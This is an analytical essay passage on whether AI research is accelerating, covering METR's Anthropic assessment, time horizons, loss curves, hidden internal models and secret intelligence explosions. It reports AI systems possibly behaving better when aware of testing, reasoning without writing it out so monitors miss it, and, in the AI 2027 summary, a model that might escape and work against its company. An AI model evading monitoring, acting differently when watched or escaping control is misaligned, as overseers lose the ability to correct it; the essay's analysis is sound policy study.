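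METR's time horizon is somewhat like the number of tasks between mistakes. It could become infinite if an AI system completed every task of the kinds METR tests, however long. That system might still be poor at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas, and another might solve much harder problems with less compute.

Ord doubts that even unlimited efficiency would be enough for tasks whose answers a computer can't check, so a completed explosion in efficiency might still leave AI worse than people at some kinds of work.

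## Whether AI progress is speeding up already

Simulations of a sudden jump usually start from full automation, but a strengthening feedback loop should speed up progress before then, while people are still doing much of the research. Several measurements from late 2026 suggest that this is happening, though they differ on how large the speed-up is.

Fast progress alone is weak evidence that progress is speeding up, because AI companies add chips and staff every year. For progress to speed up, some input to research has to grow faster than before, or ideas have to become easier to find. More AI labour could cause a speedup, but so could a burst of spending on chips, a hiring spree or a new training method that works unusually well for a year or two.

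### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

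METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This finding relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it extends to messier work.

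Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 may be the misleading estimate. Anthropic's benchmarks are also getting too easy for its best models, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

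*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged the pace to be about double. The group would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. At 1.3 times the old pace, Anthropic would gain between three and four extra months of progress a year, while at three times it would gain two extra years.

Outsiders can't narrow this range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for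 those who saw it, so full access would not have settled everything.

There are other reasons for caution. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that companies could deny it access in future if it criticises their redactions. But METR disclosed all of this itself, and its conclusion was less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own public account.

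In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

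The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress as a warning sign. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the redacted material, thinks Anthropic already has. METR is more cautious. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

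### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to only 1.2 times its earlier level. On this reading, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is much less than the fourfold gain in output that the company's research staff reported in March. Some gap is likely even if the staff were right about their own work, because extra output can duplicate other work or have to wait for experiments.

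The 80% is a guess, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A later disclosure supports that conclusion. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and often far fewer. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

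Training runs are only one use of compute, though. Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, reinforcement learning and producing training data all need a lot of it. Moving chips from safety work or serving customers to capability research could speed up progress without any help from AI. The check that Anthropic cancelled would have provided some evidence about this.

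Hiring is a less likely explanation. If λ, the return to adding researchers, is 0.5, a company would need four times as many researchers to double the pace through hiring alone. Even if λ is 1, it would need twice as many. Either increase would have to come on top of the growth that kept the earlier pace steady. METR examined the headcount data, where a jump this large would be hard to miss.

New training methods are harder to rule out. METR thinks that factors other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* places an earlier acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At the time, companies were also using more reinforcement learning and more compute to run their models, and AI agents were too weak to have done much of the research. Epoch AI found this earlier acceleration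 on three of its four measures. The exception was a set of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

So a speed-up can come from a good human idea and fade once people have used up its benefits. The acceleration of 2026 looks more like the work of AI, because AI now does so much of the labour and because METR saw internal evidence about this. But people were still running the research. METR also found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, and researchers described only "signs of life" that it might do so soon.

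### Longer and longer tasks

Time horizons can be used to check whether AI progress is speeding up without depending on one company's data. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then fitted a curve to each model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

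*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold per year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued from there, horizons would reach a 40-hour working week in two months and a 2,000-hour working year in less than two years.

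This is extremely fast, but not clearly getting faster. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes an earlier update that found a doubling about every 3.5 months among recent models, and suggests that growing spending on reinforcement learning may have been a temporary cause. The November figure is almost the same, so most of the change in pace came before the period in which METR found Anthropic speeding up.

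The two findings can both be true. The time-horizon trend covers public models from several developers, and METR's estimate for Anthropic also shrinks when it includes other developers' models. A moderate speed-up in 2026 could also be too small to see because time-horizon estimates are imprecise. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate, the horizon takes about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top.

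The interval was so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the data and has to be extrapolated. METR also had few very long tasks, and it had often estimated how long people would need for them rather than timing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Newer models may be able to do nearly all of those tasks by the time the test is ready.

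The tasks also favour what AI does best. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks in METR's November update that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that a company can hand over any three days of a researcher's work to AI.

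### A steep fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids the problem of running out of hard tasks, because no model predicts text perfectly. For each token in a text that the model has not seen, one takes the probability p that it gave to the correct token. The loss is the average over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. On 22 November, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on code from the company's codebase that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses the formula above, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability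 of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Ordinarily, each further fall of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute, so if a company adds compute at a steady rate, its loss should fall more and more slowly. OpenAI's unreleased November model, which was not included in the fit, had a loss of 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, but in nearly a year and a half at the old one.

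Anthropic's figures show a much smaller speed-up. Kaplan responded with the company's own loss curve on 4 December, and 机器之心 lists the values. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, Claude Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026, and the best internal model had 0.225 in November. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year over the first three years and about 0.043 a year since, roughly twice as fast. This may overstate the change, because the last value is for a model the company had not yet released. The two companies' values are not comparable with each other, but each curve shows how that company's pace has changed.

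The doubling fits METR's assessment well, though this could be a coincidence, since the calculation uses only three data points. The doubling also suggests that the sevenfold figure reflects something particular to OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Part of the steep fall may come from OpenAI resuming pretraining work that had stalled. OpenAI's losses alone aren't enough to tell whether AI labour, new ideas or larger training runs caused the fall.

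The curve's shape could also be an artefact of measurement. Ord worries that it is, while Mowshowitz doubts it but can't rule it out, since OpenAI says the test set is small. A model trained on more code of the same kind would do better on that test set without being better at much else. Models also split text into tokens differently. If a newer model uses fewer, longer tokens, each is harder to predict, so its loss per token can rise even though it understands the text equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this.

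Lower loss doesn't translate into ability at a fixed rate either. 机器之心 gives both numbers for several OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 was much less capable than o3, even though its loss was clearly lower. Since early 2026, loss has fallen several times as fast as before, but capability scores have not accelerated as much.

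*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more basic objection that saying progress has sped up requires a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of ability, and that no measure of AI provides one. For example, three people might have a 50%, 73% and 88% chance of beating the same person on a maths test. A scale could rate them 0, 1 and 2, but those ratings wouldn't show that the second step in ability was as large as the first. The essay compares the capabilities index to IQ, and a model's loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not linearly.

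This is a good reason not to read a sevenfold faster fall in loss as sevenfold faster progress, but a weaker reason to dismiss the change altogether. Stretching a scale smoothly can bend a straight line, but it can't easily create a sharp corner at a particular date. At the beginning of 2026, something changed in OpenAI's pretraining or in how the company measured it.

### Loss as a speed limit

Both companies published their curves as part of an argument about how to slow down. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to go below a given loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Loss is practical for this purpose because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning starts, so developers could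 use it as a warning of abilities that no test has yet revealed.

Kaplan agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight and that loss is useful for forecasting, but he objects to relying on loss as a limit. A limit between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

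He also argues that developers could easily evade a limit on loss. They could change the last phase of pretraining, or add other training goals, to make the loss look worse without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so developers would give up almost nothing by doing this. Making a model look weaker on a capability index would hurt a developer more, because it would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

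One of Kaplan's objections to a cap on pretraining is that it could make AI less safe. Companies would start from smaller base models and rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Anthropic compared four models that had gone through the same later training. On an automated audit, where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, the smallest scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Stronger base models also carry a risk. OpenAI has found that they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that monitor them to get stronger too.

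In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, became more capable even when the loss of the underlying base model stayed the same. They improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models did overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If this also held for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Halving the speed would return a company whose pace had doubled to the speed of 2024 and 2025.

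According to 机器之心, Anthropic would use loss as an early warning alongside other measures, including capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much people are still involved in that research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would also wait some days after training a new internal model before letting it work on making AI more capable. This would set a minimum generation time and so directly limit the speed of the feedback loop. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

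A combination of measures would be harder to evade than a limit on loss, but also harder to agree on. Kaplan and Pachocki both prefer measures that would have flagged the models their own companies make. The data support Kaplan's preference, since any limit that ignores reinforcement learning would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025.

### Why a doubled pace could lead to either outcome

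Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam thinks the feedback loop is still far too weak to sustain itself. A doubled pace is compatible with both views, because under the growth equation the same first year can lead to several different outcomes.

Suppose AI gives research a single boost that doubles the pace of software progress, then stops getting better at research. Chips and staff keep growing as before. Software improves faster at first, but the company reaches harder ideas sooner, so the pace falls back towards its old rate. If β is 1 and software normally doubles in 4.5 months, the pace falls to about 1.3 times the old rate after 4.5 months and below 1.1 times after a year. The company ends up only one doubling ahead of where it would have been, or 4.5 months of ordinary progress. If β is 0.36, the lasting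 gain is about a year of ordinary progress.

For the pace to stay doubled, AI's contribution has to keep growing. For it to double again and again, the feedback loop has to be strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. The table shows how much progress each case would bring, in years of progress at the old pace. In the last column, the pace doubles after every two years' worth:

| Time from now | Single boost, β = 1 | Pace stays doubled | Pace keeps doubling |
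|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 months | 1.9 | 3 | 4 |
| 21 months | 2.1 | 3.5 | 6 |

The last two columns are the same for the first year because the pace in this example rises in steps. In reality it would rise gradually, but METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is so wide that a considerable rise could go undetected. Anthropic has been ahead of its old pace for about a year, so AI probably didn't give it just a single boost that faded quickly. AI's contribution seems to have kept growing. It could keep growing until AI does all the research, or stop once AI has taken over the tasks that are easy to check.

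Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment is strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than he expected, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. A moderate rise in AI's abilities has led to a large rise in research labour, so that part of the loop is stronger than he had thought. The extra labour has also sped up progress without running into a shortage of compute, which counts against the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

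But AI companies were still adding chips while this happened. Davidson accepts that a shortage of compute could appear later, and that some algorithms may bring their full benefit only in larger training runs. A twofold speed-up while the supply of chips was growing is therefore weak evidence about what a much larger AI workforce could do with a fixed supply.

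## Why the public sees less than the company has

METR had to work inside Anthropic to find out how much the company's research had sped up. People outside an AI company can use only the models it has released, while its staff usually have something better. This internal-public gap would exist even if no company wanted to hide anything.

A new model is useful to its developer as soon as it can write code and run experiments, but preparing it for the public takes much longer. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, writes that the company has to build filters that catch dangerous requests, design the product, set up secure hosting with cloud providers, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model in skills that AI research doesn't need, such as making animated videos or slides. Meanwhile, its researchers can use the model to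 build the next one.

### What a three-month delay hides

The amount of progress that the public can't see depends on the delay and on how fast the company is moving:

hidden progress = length of the delay × pace of progress

If a company releases each model three months after finishing it, the public is three months of progress behind. If progress were ten times faster, the same delay would leave the public behind by what would take thirty months at today's pace. To keep the gap from growing, the company would have to release each model about nine days after finishing it. AI could speed up some of the testing, but probably not the work done by lawyers or cloud providers.

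The delay also postpones the first public sign of a change. Suppose a company's progress became ten times faster on 1 January. With a three-month delay, the models it released until the end of March would still show ordinary progress. By the time the first results of the speed-up reached the public, the company would be thirty months of ordinary progress ahead of its released models.

A constant delay doesn't produce a jump by itself. If a company released every small improvement exactly three months late, the public would see the same smooth curve as the staff, only later. The jumps appear because companies save up many improvements and release them together. The table assumes a three-month delay and a new public model every four months, and measures everything in months of progress at today's pace:

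| Pace inside the company | Gap just after a release | Gap just before the next release | Improvement the public sees at each release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Twice as fast | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Ten times as fast | 30 | 70 | 40 |

In the last row, each release brings more than three years of progress at once.

These figures are for AI progress as a whole. If software and compute each contribute half of today's progress, and software alone began improving ten times faster, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast as it is today. A three-month delay would then hide 16 or 17 months of progress at today's pace.

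The gap would also start smaller, and then grow, in an explosion that was still gathering speed. In the 17-month example based on Chan and colleagues' figures, a three-month delay puts the public about two-thirds of a doubling in software quality behind the company at the start, and nearly four doublings behind by the end. The company's software would go from being 1.6 times as efficient as the public's to about 14 times as efficient.

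An unreleased model can be only a few months ahead of the public one and still have a long lead by the standards of a few years ago. In November 2026, OpenAI's best unreleased model had a pretraining loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released that month. That difference is a little over two months of progress at the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, but it would have taken about 16 months at the rate for the previous four years. Loss is, however, an imperfect measure of ability.

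### Models the public couldn't use

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further improvements before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. ChatGPT amazed millions of people when it came out during those months, in November 2022, but it ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the one OpenAI already had.

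Events followed a similar order at Anthropic in 2026, but the company was less sure that it would ever release its best models. Its research teams were using Claude Mythos Preview by March. When the public first heard of the model in April, Anthropic said it had no plans for a general release. 凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) recounts how the company then introduced a restricted programme called Project Glasswing and later a public model, Fable 5.

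By then Anthropic had a newer system, Model 2, which it disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report's assessment covered only the period up to 15 July, so staff had the model for at least a month before the public knew it existed. They used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and Anthropic again had no plans to release it.

SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement", but a smaller one than Mythos Preview had been. Model 2 scored 162.8 on Anthropic's capability index, against 161.3 for Mythos 5 and 158.9 for Mythos Preview. It also completed 62.8% of a set of Anthropic's own research and development tasks, eight percentage points more than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's human researchers completed 85%. A company may therefore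 withhold a model that is only slightly better than its predecessor, so secrecy is weak evidence of how strong a model is.

The gap seems to have been larger by November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and gave no measurements, but the models' results in mathematics make the account easier to believe.

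In August, an internal OpenAI model solved ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. On 6 October, OpenAI published 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had understood almost none of the proofs yet. According to Mills, an unreleased model had helped with hundreds of the proofs. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open for more than 150 years.

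Sometimes a few outsiders get access to a model before the public does. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that it had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with the help of a non-public Anthropic model. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup's own research system directed many copies of the model and had a complete proof on the third day. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) welcomed the answer to a question that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009.

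Neither company has published how long it had these models before the proofs came out, so the full delay is known only for GPT-4. The size of the gap also can't be determined from the proofs, because PSI's system may have contributed a good deal to the result, and nobody has reported how a public model would have done with the same system and the same amount of compute.

### What researchers expected

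In August and September 2025, before most of these cases, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about what would happen to models that could greatly speed up AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep such models for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company or the government. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for themselves. The lower figure is safer to rely on because it comes with a breakdown of the answers.

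Even the lower figure isn't an estimate of what AI researchers in general believe, because the interviewers found many of the 182 people they invited through personal contacts or papers on the subject. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The reasons people gave are more informative. Twelve mentioned that a release could help competitors, ten that serving the public would use up compute needed for research, and six that others might misuse or copy the model. Ten mentioned the need for money as a reason to release.

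Several also questioned whether a company would have to choose between keeping its best model to itself and selling a new one. It could keep its best model and sell a weaker one made by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The public would then get a new product, perhaps a very good one, but not the system doing the research.

### The gap in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional scenario in which a company keeps its best model secret. In January 2027 the leading company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-2, which it continues to train every day. Agent-2 triples the speed of the company's algorithmic progress and might be able to keep running on its own if it escaped. OpenBrain decides not to release it, partly because of the danger and partly because it wants to concentrate on research. Only a small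 group at the company, a few dozen US officials and the Chinese spies inside OpenBrain know what the model can do.

By June, its successor, Agent-3, has made algorithmic progress ten times as fast as it would be without AI. In July the company releases Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 but costs a tenth as much and still outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee. To the public this looks like a sudden breakthrough, and investors rush in, but the company has already been using the more capable Agent-3.

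In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that rate, a one-month delay in disclosure leaves the public more than four years of such progress behind. The public hears of Agent-4 only in October, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo warning that the system may be working against the company. Until then, even the British government's AI testers did not know about it, because OpenBrain had promised to share models before "deployment" and took this to mean external deployment only.

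The story shows how the steps could fit together, but it isn't evidence that they will. Its authors chose the pace of progress and the timing of the leak. In November 2025, they explained that when they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were later.

The scenario assumes that OpenBrain's competitors start three to nine months behind, which gives the company plenty of time to hold models back. That assumption already looks doubtful. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same project, notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and it gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind.

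### What pushes companies to release

The need for revenue does the most to keep the gap small between what a company has and what the public sees. Chips and training are very expensive. A startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that people overrate the chance of secret models, because AI companies have to keep raising billions of dollars from investors who want to see growing sales.

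This pressure would weaken if research became the most valuable use of compute. A former researcher at a leading company suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. At that ratio, a company would serve customers only if they paid more than ten times what the compute cost. The ratio would fall as the company moved more chips to research, since additional AI researchers would increasingly duplicate work or wait for experiments. The company would therefore probably keep some customers, but it could serve them with small distilled models and reserve its best model for its own work.

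A software intelligence explosion would weaken the pressure further because it doesn't require more chips. A company with enough cash to run its existing data centres for a year could let sales stagnate. Patel expects the leading companies to reason this way, since reaching superintelligence first would be worth far more to them than extra revenue from current models. That is plausible if they are confident that an explosion is under way, but otherwise giving up customers would be a very expensive gamble.

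Competition gives a company reasons both to release its best model and to hold it back. A company that holds back may lose customers to a rival that releases a similar model. But a release can help rivals, who can use the model in their own research or learn from its output. If all the leading companies decided that research mattered more than sales, competition would not force any of them to release a model. Close competition also does less to limit the gap between released and internal models as progress speeds up, because a one-month lead at ten times today's pace equals ten months of progress at today's pace.

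Companies have a reason to show what they have because it helps them recruit researchers, and interviewees also described a culture of boasting. Both make a breakthrough harder to keep quiet, but a company can show off a model without releasing it. OpenAI and Anthropic impressed mathematicians around the world with models that hardly any of them could use. Once AI does most of the research, a company also has less need to attract new researchers, and so less reason to show what it has.

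The need for user feedback probably lasts longest. AI companies know little about most other industries, and customers find uses and faults that the developer would miss. But AI research needs little of this feedback, so a company that didn't release its models could fall behind in law or medicine while its research continued to accelerate.

With these forces weakening, Patel wants a rule that limits the gap directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that includes a waiting period before a company may use a new model to develop a more capable one. The wait could be 60 to 90 days at first. Patel would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days of that time. A company could still have a newer model waiting, but it could only develop a successor with a model the public had already used.

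One objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company which can't control a model well enough to release it shouldn't trust it to build the next one. This is convincing where the danger comes from the model itself, since poor monitoring is at least as serious a problem inside the company. It is less convincing for misuse, because a company can choose which employees use a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but can't vet everyone who would use it after a public release.

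## Why a company might hide a jump, and whether it could

Slow releases leave the public months behind an AI company even when it isn't trying to hide anything. A company could also decide to keep an intelligence explosion secret. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this somewhat unlikely but plausible. The main worry is that outsiders would have no say in very high-stakes decisions.

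### Motives for secrecy

The essay suggests several motives, and each would lead a company to hide different things from different people:

| Motive | What the company would hide | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals might race harder to catch up | That its research has sped up | Other AI companies |
| A foreign state could steal the system and use it to catch up | The model and the methods behind it | Foreign intelligence agencies |
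| Officials might slow the project down or nationalise it | How powerful its AI has become | Its own government |
| People might panic about a catastrophe or about losing their jobs | What its AI can do | The public |
| Its government might want a military advantage | Almost everything | Everyone except that government |

Fear of theft is a weak reason to hide the whole explosion, because a company can guard a model closely and still tell the public what the model can do. The essay raises the concern that tighter security would also make companies more secretive about everything else.

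Fear of rivals is a stronger motive. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that companies will see the race as winner-takes-all. A company might then stop even talking about its best models, so that competitors couldn't learn how far behind they were.

But silence may achieve little if competitors are already going as fast as they can. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes how its author used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but now thinks they will race about as hard either way. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task.) A company that wants its rivals to slow down may even do better by being open. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes a game-theory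 analysis by MIT and Columbia researchers, which suggests that rival AI firms could slow down together if they had enough trust and transparency.

A company's leaders would want to hide a jump from the government if they feared nationalisation, but they would have to tell officials a great deal if they were building AI for the military. AI Futures Project expects them to tell the White House. If the president knew nothing, a whistleblower could alarm the government into shutting the project down. A president who already supported the project would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

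An intelligence explosion could be hidden from the public even if foreign governments knew about it. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding, but the Soviet Union still found out. AI Futures Project expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret AI project in the same way. This weakens the case for secrecy, since the main adversary would know anyway, but it would not help the public, because a foreign intelligence agency would have little reason to announce what it had discovered.

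### How few people would have to know

Large secret projects often fail because so many people have to know about them. The central argument of the essay is that an intelligence explosion would need far fewer, since AI would do most of the research. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each person who knows has a 1% chance of revealing the secret during the project, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody reveals it is then 0.99ⁿ for n people:

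| People who know | Chance that the secret holds |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 30 | 74% |

In the essay's scenario, a very small team of scientists directs thousands of AI workers. These workers could not go home, resign or call a journalist, and the company could monitor everything they did. Controls this strict would make a human workforce miserable and unproductive, but would have few drawbacks with AI. The company might also need to keep the secret for only a few months, because a software explosion could be over by then.

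This doesn't describe today's companies. As of September 2026, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up or pause a system. Hundreds of employees at a company like OpenAI can see how fast the research is going. If AI later took over their work, they would still remember the trend, and many would notice if their colleagues stopped talking about it. The small-staff argument is strongest if the jump is sudden, or if the company cuts its research staff before the jump begins.

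One reviewer of the essay doubted that AI companies would reorganise themselves around a small team and a large AI workforce, since they are slow to change course and tend to respect what their employees want. The author found this reasonable but gave it little weight, reasoning that a determined leadership could reorganise the company anyway.

Employees already talk about unreleased models, as Mills's two dozen sources show, but the public might not believe what they say. According to the essay, many people would probably dismiss a claim that AI was massively speeding up research as more hype from the AI industry.

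The argument also assumes that AI workers would follow orders. A model trained to be honest might refuse to help mislead the public. AI Futures Project lists whether an AI system should ever blow the whistle as one of the questions a secret project's leaders would have to settle. The leaders could decide that it never should, but they would then be relying on training that few outsiders had checked.

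### Money, customers and rivals

A secret project would still have to pay for its chips. The essay roughly extrapolates that an intelligence explosion would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, and it takes $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. Private investors have funded projects of that size before, including the Channel Tunnel ($21 billion in today's money) and the Gorgon gas project in Australia ($54 billion). But those investors knew what they were buying, and a company would find it harder to raise that much for a project it would not describe.

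A company may no longer need to ask investors for new money to run an intelligence explosion. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about nine times the top of the essay's main range and 90 times the bottom. The comparison is loose, because the commitments also cover serving customers. Still, a company operating on this scale could run an explosion on chips it had already ordered for its ordinary business.

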